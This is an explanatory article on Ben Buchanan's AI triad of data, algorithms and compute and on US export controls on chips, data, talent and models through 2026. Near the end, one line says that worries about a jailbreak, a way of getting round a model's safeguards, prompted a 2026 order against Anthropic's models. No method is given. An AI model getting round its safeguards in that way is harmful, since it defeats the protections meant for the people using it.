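# Ben Buchanan's AI Triad: Data, Algorithms and Computing Power as a Framework for Policy

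## What is the AI triad, and where did it come from?

The AI triad is a framework that traces the abilities of modern artificial intelligence to three inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. Ben Buchanan named the triad in August 2020 in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, which examines what each input means for government policy. He wrote the paper for officials without technical training, and his employer, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), published it. It opens with a 13-word sentence that, according to Buchanan, holds everything policymakers need to know about the technology: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The sentence isn't enough on its own, though, because most of its terms need explaining.

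### The terms in the sentence

In machine learning, a computer works out its own rules from examples. An earlier primer, *Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller, 2017), uses a spam filter to show how this differs from ordinary programming. A programmer can tell the filter to block every email with "cheap imported drugs" in the subject line, but a spammer can get past it by writing "discounted" instead of "cheap". A machine-learning filter starts with emails that people have already sorted and picks out the many small features that separate the junk from the rest.

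Before machine learning took over, the dominant approach was the expert system, in which people wrote down human knowledge in a form that a computer could process. Buchanan's example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and drew heavily on material that grandmasters had supplied in advance. The example is a little loose, because the grandmasters' knowledge was only part of how Deep Blue worked. CSET's *Glossary* describes it as a rule-based program that relied on exhaustive search, meaning that it checked huge numbers of possible moves. Deep Blue still illustrates the contrast that matters for the triad, because it ran algorithms on powerful hardware but got its rules from people rather than from training data.

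An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure. Machine-learning algorithms fall into three classes, which differ mainly in what they learn from:

- **Supervised learning** uses examples that come with the right answer attached, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam". Buchanan and Miller compare the system to a box with thousands of adjustable knobs. The computer makes a prediction, a formula measures the error, and the computer turns the knobs to make the error smaller.
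- **Unsupervised learning** uses examples without answers and looks for structure in them. A company might want to sort its customers into three groups. One common method places three centre points at random among the customer records, then keeps moving the points until each sits in the middle of its own cluster.
- **Reinforcement learning** puts a program in an environment where it acts and collects rewards. The company DeepMind built one in 2015 that played video games with nothing to go on except the screen and the score. It began with random moves, and over hundreds or thousands of rounds it became good enough to beat professional players at more than three-quarters of the games it tried.

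Buchanan's paper focuses on deep learning, a design that can be used for any of these classes. Deep learning uses neural networks, which are made of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, does a calculation and passes the result upward. In a network that recognises images, the early layers may respond to edges and the later ones to ears or noses. The knobs in Buchanan and Miller's comparison are the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that govern how strongly one unit affects the next. Training adjusts these numbers, and the finished set is called the model weights.

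Training data is what the system learns from. It may be a fixed collection of text or pictures, but in reinforcement learning the system produces much of its own data by acting. Compute, the industry's word for computing power, covers both the calculations and the chips that perform them. Engineers count the calculations in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

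### GPT-3 as a worked example

Buchanan uses GPT-3, a text generator that OpenAI had introduced a few months earlier, to show how the three inputs work together. By his account, the engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them to about 540 gigabytes of text. They then built an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters that learned to predict the next word in a passage, and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

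*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the technical paper, gives 570 gigabytes rather than 540, and that figure covers only the filtered web pages. Brown, Mann and colleagues began with 45 terabytes of compressed text from a public archive of the web. They trained a separate program to recognise pages that resembled writing of known quality, kept mostly those, and removed near-duplicates. They also added two collections of books, English Wikipedia and a set of pages gathered by following links. So the data had already passed through an algorithm, running on computers, before the main training started.

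Brown and colleagues measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Their full collection had roughly 500 billion tokens, and the training run processed 300 billion. The engineers sampled more heavily from the sources they thought were better, so the run went through Wikipedia more than three times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages.

Buchanan credits GPT-3's engineers with devising a clever algorithm, which is more than they claim. Brown and colleagues write that they reused the architecture of GPT-2, an earlier model with 1.5 billion parameters, apart from a change to the way the network relates each word to the words before it. Most of what was new about GPT-3 was its size. Its 175 billion parameters also don't fit neatly under the algorithm. Engineers choose how many parameters a network has, but training sets their values, which depend on all three inputs.

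The run used 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. One petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for 24 hours, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the whole run took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. Buchanan writes in his introduction of "quadrillions of calculations", which is true but far understates the total of about 314 million quadrillion.

A rule of thumb gives the same figure from the other two inputs:

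compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token in training. Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters to reduce the network's error takes about twice as much computation, or four more operations. This count excludes the step that compares tokens with one another, which typically adds less than a tenth in models like these. With the exact parameter count of 174.6 billion, the total is 6 × (1.746 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP.

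The match is no independent confirmation, because Brown and colleagues obtained their total by this same count and did not meter the machines. There is better evidence for the method in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis that also goes by the name "AI and Compute". It estimates the compute behind AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network, in two ways. Counting the operations gives 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. Working from the number of chips, their speed and the days they ran gives 0.0058. (GPT-3 took more than 600,000 times as much.)

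The rule also shows how closely the inputs depend on one another. The number of parameters is a choice about the algorithm and the number of tokens is a quantity of data, so an engineer who settles both has very nearly settled the compute bill as well. Brown and colleagues list the figures for several models of the period:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP per parameter per token | Total FLOP |
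|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2 trillion | 6 | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 2.7B (a smaller version) | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| T5-11B | 11 billion | 1 trillion | 3 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 6 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

RoBERTa-Large and the smaller GPT-3 model took about the same compute to train, but the GPT-3 model was seven times larger and trained on much less text. T5-11B needed 3 operations per parameter per token, while the others needed 6, because its design uses only half of its parameters on any one token. A change of algorithm can therefore change how much compute it takes to train a network of a given size on a given amount of data.

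The rule does not predict how good the resulting model will be. Brown and colleagues compared models of many sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve, a power law, as training compute rose. On such a curve, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by roughly the same proportion. The finding assumes that engineers use the compute efficiently, with enough data and a sensible network size, so it does not justify treating compute as the only input that matters.

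### Earlier lists of ingredients

Buchanan wrote that computer scientists had long used this division to study machine learning, and the same ideas are easy to find in print before 2020. The computer scientist Eric Horvitz told US senators that more data, more computing power and better methods had all contributed to the progress of AI. Miailhe and Hodes (2018), writing for a policy audience, attributed the field's revival to big data, machine learning and cloud supercomputing. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for Congress, dated the explosion of interest in AI to around 2010 and named big data and improved machine-learning methods among three developments behind it.

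Buchanan had grouped data, algorithms and computing power together three years before he named them the AI triad. In their 2017 primer, he and Miller attributed the successes of machine learning to "innovative algorithms, powerful computers, and rich data". But they devoted a section to data and none to computing power. They relied on a 2001 experiment by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, in which the amount of training data affected accuracy more than the choice of learning method did.

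That was a common view at the time, and Beau Cronin had put it most sharply in *The dynamic forces shaping AI* (2016). He counted four ingredients: data, compute, algorithms and the talent to combine them. All four were necessary, he argued, so what mattered was which were scarce. Anyone could download algorithms for free. Compute was "fully commoditized", since about a dollar an hour rented a machine that would have ranked among the world's top supercomputers in the early 1990s. Skilled people were hard to find, and large datasets were even harder to get. He concluded that anyone worried about a few large companies dominating AI should look to data and talent rather than hardware and algorithms.

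Cronin expected the balance to shift and mentioned new chip designs that might make compute expensive again, but the shift was already under way. In a 2018 analysis, OpenAI named the three inputs that Buchanan would later use (algorithmic innovation, data and compute) and reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing roughly tenfold each year. New chips explained part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. By then the hardware for the largest runs cost several million dollars, which suggests that compute was not a cheap commodity. OpenAI focused on compute because anyone with the technical details can count operations, whereas progress in algorithms and data is difficult to track.

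Jeffrey Ding, then at the University of Oxford, came closest to Buchanan's use of the idea. In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding (2018) named four drivers of AI development: hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. He sorted the Chinese government's measures by the driver each one served. He placed state support for favoured chip companies and the purchase of foreign ones under hardware, restrictions on moving data across the border under data, recruitment of scientists under research, and public investment funds under the commercial sector. He scored countries on each driver and estimated that China held 17 per cent of the world's AI potential and the United States 33 per cent. China led only in access to data, and the two countries would have drawn level only if data mattered more than four times as much as each of the other drivers.

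Both the list and the practice of grouping policies under its headings predate Buchanan's 2020 paper. Ding had described what one government was doing, whereas Buchanan turned the list into general advice, with policies for each input that an official could choose to pursue. He also cut the list to three items, dropping talent and the commercial sector as separate categories, and gave it a short, memorable name. Not everyone has kept to the shorter version. AI Now Institute's *Computational Power and AI* (2023), for example, cites Buchanan's paper when it names compute, data and skilled labour as the things needed to build AI.

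Buchanan's background helps explain the emphasis on policy. He had trained in war studies at King's College London, and in 2017 he was researching cybersecurity and statecraft at Harvard and had just published his first book on the subject. CSET had opened only in January 2019, within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, to study the security effects of new technologies, and it planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing (Hwang 2020, *Shaping the Terrain of AI Competition*). Buchanan later joined the Biden White House, and he discusses his time there in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*.

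Buchanan wrote about the triad twice in the summer of 2020, and the two texts are easy to confuse. The CSET paper sets out all three inputs without settling on a permanent order of importance. In his *Foreign Affairs* article, *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, he argues that policymakers already give data and algorithms plenty of attention but give compute far too little, and that advanced computing power is "a powerful point of leverage between nations". Four years earlier, Cronin had thought hardware hardly deserved policymakers' attention.

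## Which of the three inputs can a government control?

Buchanan's policy advice in the CSET paper depends on which input a government's officials expect to matter most.

If algorithms matter most, the scarce resource is people who can invent and improve them, so the government should compete for talent. It can grant visas to foreign researchers, pay for technical education and retrain workers from other fields. If data matters most, the government should work on access to datasets and on the bias in them. A system that learns from records of past human decisions also learns the prejudices behind them, and its output can look neutral because a machine produced it. If compute matters most, the government can use export controls to keep hardware from rivals and public support to give domestic researchers compute they couldn't otherwise afford.

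Buchanan does not rank the inputs permanently, so an official could accept the whole paper and spend most of the money on visas, or on chips. Buchanan is wary of chip controls, which might hold China back for years but give it a reason to build its own chip industry.

### The case for putting compute first

In his *Foreign Affairs* article, Buchanan ranks computing power above the other two inputs. Data and algorithms are critical, he writes, "but they mean little without the compute to back them up."

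As part of his case, Buchanan cites OpenAI's finding that the compute used by the top AI projects grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. If a phone battery that lasted one day in 2012 had improved at the same rate, it would have lasted more than 800 years by 2018. Moore's law, the trend by which the power of leading chips doubles about every 24 months, would account for only an eightfold rise over those six years.

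CSET has called that pace unsustainable because of cost, hardware supply and engineering difficulties, but growth has stayed fast. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable systems doubled about every six months over 13 years, a 350-million-fold increase.

The other part of Buchanan's case is geography. According to the *Foreign Affairs* article, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment. China imported 84 per cent of its chips, and foreign companies made half of those produced inside the country, so Chinese companies met only about 8 per cent of the country's demand. Catching up was also getting more expensive, because a new chip factory cost more than $20 billion and the cost was doubling every four years.

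Buchanan therefore suggests export controls, preferably on chipmaking equipment rather than chips. He reasons that controls on chips might help Chinese chip companies grow faster by removing Western competition, whereas China was less likely to develop the equipment on its own. He adds that the time to act was probably running out. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) summarise his view as a claim that compute gave the United States a "uniquely durable" advantage. That claim is stronger than the article's, which describes a lead the country could lose, and much stronger than the CSET paper's.

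The growth figures show how much compute developers bought, but not how much it helped them. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers had repeatedly made short-term progress by trying to build their own knowledge into AI systems. But since the 1950s, he wrote, breakthroughs had more often come from simple, general methods that could make use of more compute.

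Sutton's essay is one researcher's reading of history. The scaling laws that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 put numbers on a similar idea. For language models, the power law between compute and prediction error is

loss ≈ a × C^(−α)

Loss is the prediction error, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants fitted to the results. The researchers estimated α at about 0.05 when engineers use the compute efficiently. A tenfold increase in compute then cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89.

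They found similar curves for the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the scaling laws alone don't show that compute matters more than data. Compute stands out because enlarging either the model or the dataset requires more of it, so a compute budget limits both. Gupta and Reddie argue that this is how compute became a convenient single measure of how advanced a model is.

Sastry and colleagues point out that algorithms also matter, because better network designs and training methods make the curve steeper. They add that the laws predict loss more reliably than performance on particular tasks. They acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, which needs more compute than some other kinds of AI, makes compute look more important.

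### Importance and control are separate questions

An export control works only if the rival needs the input and has no good substitute. Even an essential input may be impossible to withhold. The transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, made training far more efficient, but its inventors published it in 2017 and anyone can read the paper. A government can easily block the sale of a component, but this does little if its rival can buy the component elsewhere.

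People often confuse how much an input matters with how easily a government can control it. In testimony in June 2026, Feith said of the contest with China that "the decisive factor is likely to be compute", and in the same sentence that America and its allies have a substantial advantage there. That advantage makes compute useful to Washington, but it isn't evidence that compute is decisive. Gupta and Reddie see the same confusion in US policy, where officials came to treat compute as a measure of danger because they could count chips, license their sale and audit data centres.

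Six months before the triad paper came out, another CSET paper dealt solely with control. In *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) examines whether export controls on each input would work and what downsides they would have for the United States.

Flynn argues that export controls on general-purpose software and untrained algorithms would fail and do harm. Private companies, many of them American, publish the main software libraries for free because they want people to use them, and many of the algorithms inside are decades old. Flynn compares a library to a machine shop where engineers make specialised tools. Closing the libraries to foreigners would slow American research, drive away foreign talent and anger the companies whose help the government wants. He accepts controls on some finished products built with the libraries, such as surveillance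 software. The makers earn money by selling these products, so they already try to prevent copying, and existing export rules could cover them.

Buchanan divides data in the same way, opposing new controls on most datasets but supporting controls on data that could train a military system. The US munitions list already covered such data.

Flynn expects controls to work on chipmaking equipment. The machines are easy to define and track, and companies in the United States (47 per cent), Japan (30 per cent) and the Netherlands (17 per cent) supplied nearly all of them. His main example is photolithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. A single company built a few dozen of these machines a year, at $116 million each, and could not keep up with its orders. They are hard to smuggle because they are so large and rare, and copying them would take decades of experience.

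Flynn advises against broad controls on chips until stronger controls on chipmaking equipment are in place. He argues that blocking chips while still selling the equipment gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and the means to supply it. His evidence is the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. By his account, export controls stopped Intel from shipping processors for it in 2016, so China used its own chips. Less than a year and a half later, it was the fastest supercomputer in the world, and it kept the title for two years.

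The dates in this account can't be right, because TaihuLight already topped the rankings in June 2016. The United States had blocked the sale of Intel's chips in 2015, and those chips were meant to upgrade a different machine, Tianhe-2. China had also been developing its Sunway processors for years. The episode shows that China could build a leading supercomputer without Intel, but it is weak evidence that export controls caused it to do so.

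Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* offers a more general reply to Flynn's warning. It argues that China already expects to lose access to American chips and will subsidise its own industry whatever the United States does. On that view, strict controls now add little to China's drive for self-sufficiency. The argument is stronger today than it would have been in 2020, when broad chip controls were only a proposal. The United States did start with equipment. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) dates the first controls on equipment for China to 2019 and those on AI chips to 2022.

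### Four properties of compute

Flynn wrote about what to keep from China. Sastry and colleagues argue more broadly that compute is the easiest input to govern, both at home and abroad, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Governments can detect large computing sites by the power and space they use. Sastry and colleagues describe a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each eight-chip server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers need about 25 megawatts before cooling. An owner could still hide a site underground or inside another industrial building. Finding a site also doesn't reveal what its computers are doing, since most data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

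Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. A chip can also do only so much work at once, so one person's use leaves less for others. But once someone has published data or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government learned this in the 1970s, when it tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Measuring compute mostly means counting chips and checking their specifications, such as speed and memory. Skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, vary by field and favour older researchers.

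The supply chain is concentrated at several steps. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre graphics chips, the main type used for AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC made most of the world's advanced AI chips and depended on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes. Sastry and colleagues note that this concentration strengthens the other three properties but could change.

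They rate compute high on all four. Data rates medium for excludability and quantifiability and low for the other two. Algorithms rate medium for quantifiability and supply-chain concentration and low for the other two. The ratings are the writers' own judgements, but they agree with the conclusions Flynn reached by looking at export controls alone.

| Input | How much does it matter? | How easily can a government control it? |
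|---|---|---|
| Data | More data reduces loss if model size and compute keep pace | Hard once people have copied it; easier for specific sensitive datasets |
| Algorithms | Better designs get more out of the same data and compute | Hard, because researchers publish them and companies give software away |
| Compute | More compute reduces loss, and the budget limits both model size and data | Easiest: Sastry and colleagues rate it high on all four properties, and Flynn would start with equipment |

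Compute clearly leads only on the second question, and that lead may shrink. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint.

A government can also distribute compute, thanks to the same properties that let it withhold it. In *Foreign Affairs*, Buchanan worried that few if any academics could have afforded the compute for GPT-3, and that research would shift to large companies as a result. The United States now shares such resources through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource. CSET's *AI System to Model Innovation* recommends expanding this programme to cover compute for running existing models as well as training new ones.

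### Controls on data and talent

Recent attempts to control data and talent should show whether they are as hard to control as they seem. The most ambitious attempt to control data is a US rule that took effect in April 2025 and limits the transfer of Americans' sensitive personal data to certain foreign countries. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page calls the measures "effectively export controls" and lists developing AI among the uses of the data that worry the government.

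The rule names six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. According to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026), it applies to personal data only above certain volumes, which can be as low as the genomic data of 100 people, and it counts everything a company sends to the same counterparty over 12 months. It covers certain government-related data in any amount. Removing names from the records does not exempt them.

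The rule bans some deals, such as selling covered data to a company based in one of the six countries. It allows others, such as hiring a supplier from one of those countries, if the American company meets security requirements, has an independent audit every year and keeps records for ten years. Civil penalties can reach $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

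A government can put real but narrow limits on data. GPT-3 learned mostly from public web pages, while the rule covers health, financial, location and similar records. It regulates the people who hold the data now and can't retrieve copies that have already left the country. It also depends on companies knowing what data they have and who can see it, which is harder to check than a shipment of chips. Anderson and colleagues describe enforcement as active, but the cases they name are all private lawsuits. The rule fits Flynn's advice to aim at sensitive datasets, although he expected modest extensions of existing law to be enough.

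A government may do better by increasing the supply of data at home. *The Data Crunch*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports that leading AI companies have used up much of the data that is open and easy to collect. Many of the most valuable remaining datasets are proprietary or poorly organised. The report suggests that American negotiators seek access to data in trade deals, which fits Buchanan's advice on data.

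The United States has recently moved against that advice on talent. In September 2025 the government announced a $100,000 fee for new petitions for the H-1B, its main visa for skilled foreign workers. The next month China introduced its K visa, which lets young science and technology graduates come without a job offer. Visas give a government strong control over who enters, but researchers it turns away can take their skills elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues add that privacy and freedom of association rightly limit how far a government can control people.

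Shutting foreigners out would be especially damaging to American AI. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) cite a count in which more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States had trained abroad. They write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading companies are foreign-born.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The order would also have shut the industry's many engineers who are foreign nationals out of the models they were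 building.

The department has since reversed its decision on Fable 5. While the order stood, it worked in the sense that one company held the models and could switch them off. The order gave the department no such control over the Chinese company Z.ai, which released its GLM-5.2 model the next day for anyone to download and run.

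## Did the triad shape export controls and other rules on compute?

Buchanan brought his ideas about compute into the Biden White House when he joined it in 2021. In October 2022, the administration cut off China's access to advanced AI chips and to much of the equipment for making them. The triad paper's own influence is much harder to show. No known document credits it with the controls, and when Buchanan recalls what he believed at the time, he cites his *Foreign Affairs* article instead.

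### What the October 2022 controls restricted

The Commerce Department's export-control office announced the rules on 7 October 2022. They covered chips and chipmaking equipment, the two options Buchanan had raised in 2020, as well as several things he had not mentioned.

A chip needed an export licence if it could both perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, explains the second threshold in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Training a large model means linking many chips together, so a limit on link speed covers data-centre chips but not the ones in games consoles. Officials told sellers to expect a refusal, which made the licence requirement a ban in practice.

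The ban also applied to foreign companies. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Every advanced chip factory depends on American equipment, so a Chinese company could not design a chip of this class and have it made in Taiwan.

For equipment, the thresholds depended on what a Chinese factory produced. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists them:

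- processors and other logic chips with modern three-dimensional transistors, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below;
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or below;
- NAND, or flash storage, with 128 layers or more.

The department would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories above these lines and would judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories, and exporters needed one to supply parts for a Chinese equipment industry. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, had begun mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel.

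The equipment rules dealt with a problem that had worried both Buchanan and Flynn. A month earlier, the department had sent letters to Nvidia and AMD stopping sales of their best chips to China, and critics replied that the lost revenue would go to Chinese competitors. Allen thinks this objection was right about the chip restrictions alone, but that with the equipment rules in place, Chinese designers would gain customers and have nobody able to manufacture their chips.

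### From CSET to the White House

Buchanan has given two long accounts of how this came about. The first is CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), an interview with Allen that December, six weeks before the administration left office. In it, Buchanan describes a group of officials, naming himself, Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, who thought computing power was central to AI and saw that America and its allies held an extraordinarily strong position in it. In the second, recorded for ChinaTalk a year later, he adds Saif Khan and Teddy Collins to the group.

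Several of these people had ties to the paper or to CSET. Buchanan thanks Chhabra and Collins in the paper. Khan came from CSET, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, also went to work at the White House. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* cites a WIRED report that traces the key work on the controls to people who overlapped at CSET and the White House science office, including Matheny, Chhabra and Buchanan.

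That is good evidence that the group had influence but weaker evidence that the paper did, since colleagues share many ideas and these colleagues had already been writing about chips. Buchanan tells ChinaTalk that "many of us had written about this in 2019 and 2020". He recalls an official congratulating "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory and then telling him that government was practice. By his account, the theory was the easy part, and the group spent 2021 and 2022 getting the rest of the government to act.

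The CSIS interview is the closest thing to direct evidence. Allen asks whether Buchanan had the coming general-purpose models in mind in 2022. Buchanan says he was convinced of the importance of computing power before he entered government. When Allen mentions "The AI Triad", Buchanan cites the Foreign Affairs article instead, which he says argued for looking at computing power instead of data. He also cites that article to ChinaTalk. The article fits the policy better than "The AI Triad" does, because only the article puts compute first.

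His explanation of why he believed this is another reason to give the triad somewhat less credit. He says the scaling laws and GPT-3 were enough to convince him "and others heading to the Biden administration". Those results were public, so someone who had never heard of the triad could have studied them, looked at who made the chips, and arrived at the same policy.

The group also did not keep using the three-part division. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, by then at Anthropic, says the race to build the best models is about "power, talent, and chips", of which only chips come from Buchanan's list. Buchanan himself, speaking to Allen about what modern AI requires, lists capital, chips, data and electricity. These passing remarks are weak evidence, but if the framework had organised the group's thinking, one might expect it to show up more often.

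### Other reasons for the same policy

The official case for the controls was military. The main rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and human rights abuses. Allen says Chinese procurement records show American chips in nuclear weapons work. He also notes that the law requires an agency to give certain justifications, but not to list every reason it had. Buchanan won't speak for his colleagues' motives, but he calls the military facts indisputable and says "that's kind of all you need."

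So an official could have backed the controls without any view about what drives AI. Allen's 2022 analysis suggests a possible reason, the failure to enforce earlier restrictions. After Washington blocked Intel's sales to Chinese military supercomputer centres in 2015, shell companies kept buying the chips for them. If the government couldn't separate military buyers from commercial ones, its remaining option was to block sales to all of them.

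Still, officials stated the wider aim publicly. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including computing. According to Arnold & Porter's *US Government Expands Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau tied the new rules to that speech at a public briefing on 13 October. Buchanan concedes to Allen that the regulatory filing does not contain the argument. Allen thinks the administration did not explicitly describe compute's central role until two years later, in its national security memorandum on AI.

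Others also advocated export controls. The National Security Commission on AI, which Eric Schmidt chaired and on which Matheny served, called in 2021 for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* described the advantage that the United States and its allies held at nearly every step of chip production, which is closer to a working plan for the controls than anything in the triad paper. The first Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands in 2018 to block the sale of an advanced chipmaking machine to China.

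Buchanan's belief in the importance of compute probably influenced the export controls, given his job and his own testimony. The triad paper may have helped officials follow the argument, but the controls had enough other causes that they would very likely have looked much the same without it.

### The rules from 2023 to 2025

Nvidia soon found a way around the first chip threshold. The rule measured processing power by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation, so 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers gave a score of 4,800. It restricted only chips that exceeded its limits on both processing power and connection speed, so Nvidia could keep the A100's full processing power, slow down its connections and sell the result in China as the A800.

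The government closed this gap on 17 October 2023, the date CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* gives for the tightening. The revised rule dropped the test of link speed. It restricted any chip scoring 4,800 or more, and also chips scoring at least 1,600 if they packed enough performance into each square millimetre. The second test, performance density, stops a buyer from assembling the same power out of smaller chips. Nvidia then designed the H20 to stay below the new limits. Its specifications show how the four chips fare:

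| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Allowed | Allowed |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted | Restricted |

Two weeks later President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which applied compute thresholds within the United States. Companies had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, roughly 320 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The threshold was 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 11.6 days to reach 10²⁶ operations.

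The order used compute as a measure and did not try to withhold it from anyone. Buchanan's connection to it is also fairly close, since he tells Allen that the same people wrote the administration's main AI documents. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025.

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration extended the export controls to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. Allen suggested to Buchanan that memory is less closely connected to weapons than processors are. Buchanan had not worked on the rule, but he defended it on the technical grounds that this memory had become vital to AI chips, including for training large systems.

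The administration's most ambitious rule came in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) set out controls on chip exports to most of the world, with close allies exempt. Other countries each received an allocation of chips. The Commerce Department would generally approve licences until a country had used up its allocation, and generally refuse them afterwards. The largest approved American cloud companies could build abroad without separate licences if they kept at least half of their controlled chips in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country that was not a close ally.

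The same rule restricted model weights for the first time. The 2025 announcement describes the controls on weights as new, and the October 2022 announcement does not list them, so Transformer is wrong to include them in the 2022 controls. The 2025 controls applied to closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, unless the best openly available model was already more powerful. The government thus used a compute threshold even when it regulated finished models.

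In May 2025, two days before the main requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so companies never had to comply.

### Selling chips to China again

The new administration imposed a licence requirement on Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, announced in July that it would grant licences, and agreed in August to do so in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes how Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, had learned to bypass the bureaucracy and deal directly with the president.

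In December 2025 Trump went further and said he would approve sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing score. Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Transformer reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, held that Chinese AI running on American chips was better than giving China a reason to build its own chips. Buchanan had raised that danger in his 2020 CSET paper as a cost of chip controls, and Sacks used it to argue for lifting them.

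Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* offers a second defence of looser controls. It argues that if no breakthrough is near, strict controls shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market for little gain. This argument depends on the paper's claim that AI progress had plateaued, which the models of 2026 have disproved.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, testified in July that only a very small quantity of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). American reluctance doesn't seem to be the cause, since three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Perry World House notes that Beijing had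 not yet approved the imports, which suggests that China wants to protect its own chipmakers even when it can buy American chips.

By June 2026 the government was restricting models more abruptly than chips. Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2026) traces the order against Anthropic's Fable 5 to worries about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) and to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive. The Commerce Department sent the order in a private letter to the company, as it had done with Nvidia and AMD in 2022.

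### The position in December 2026

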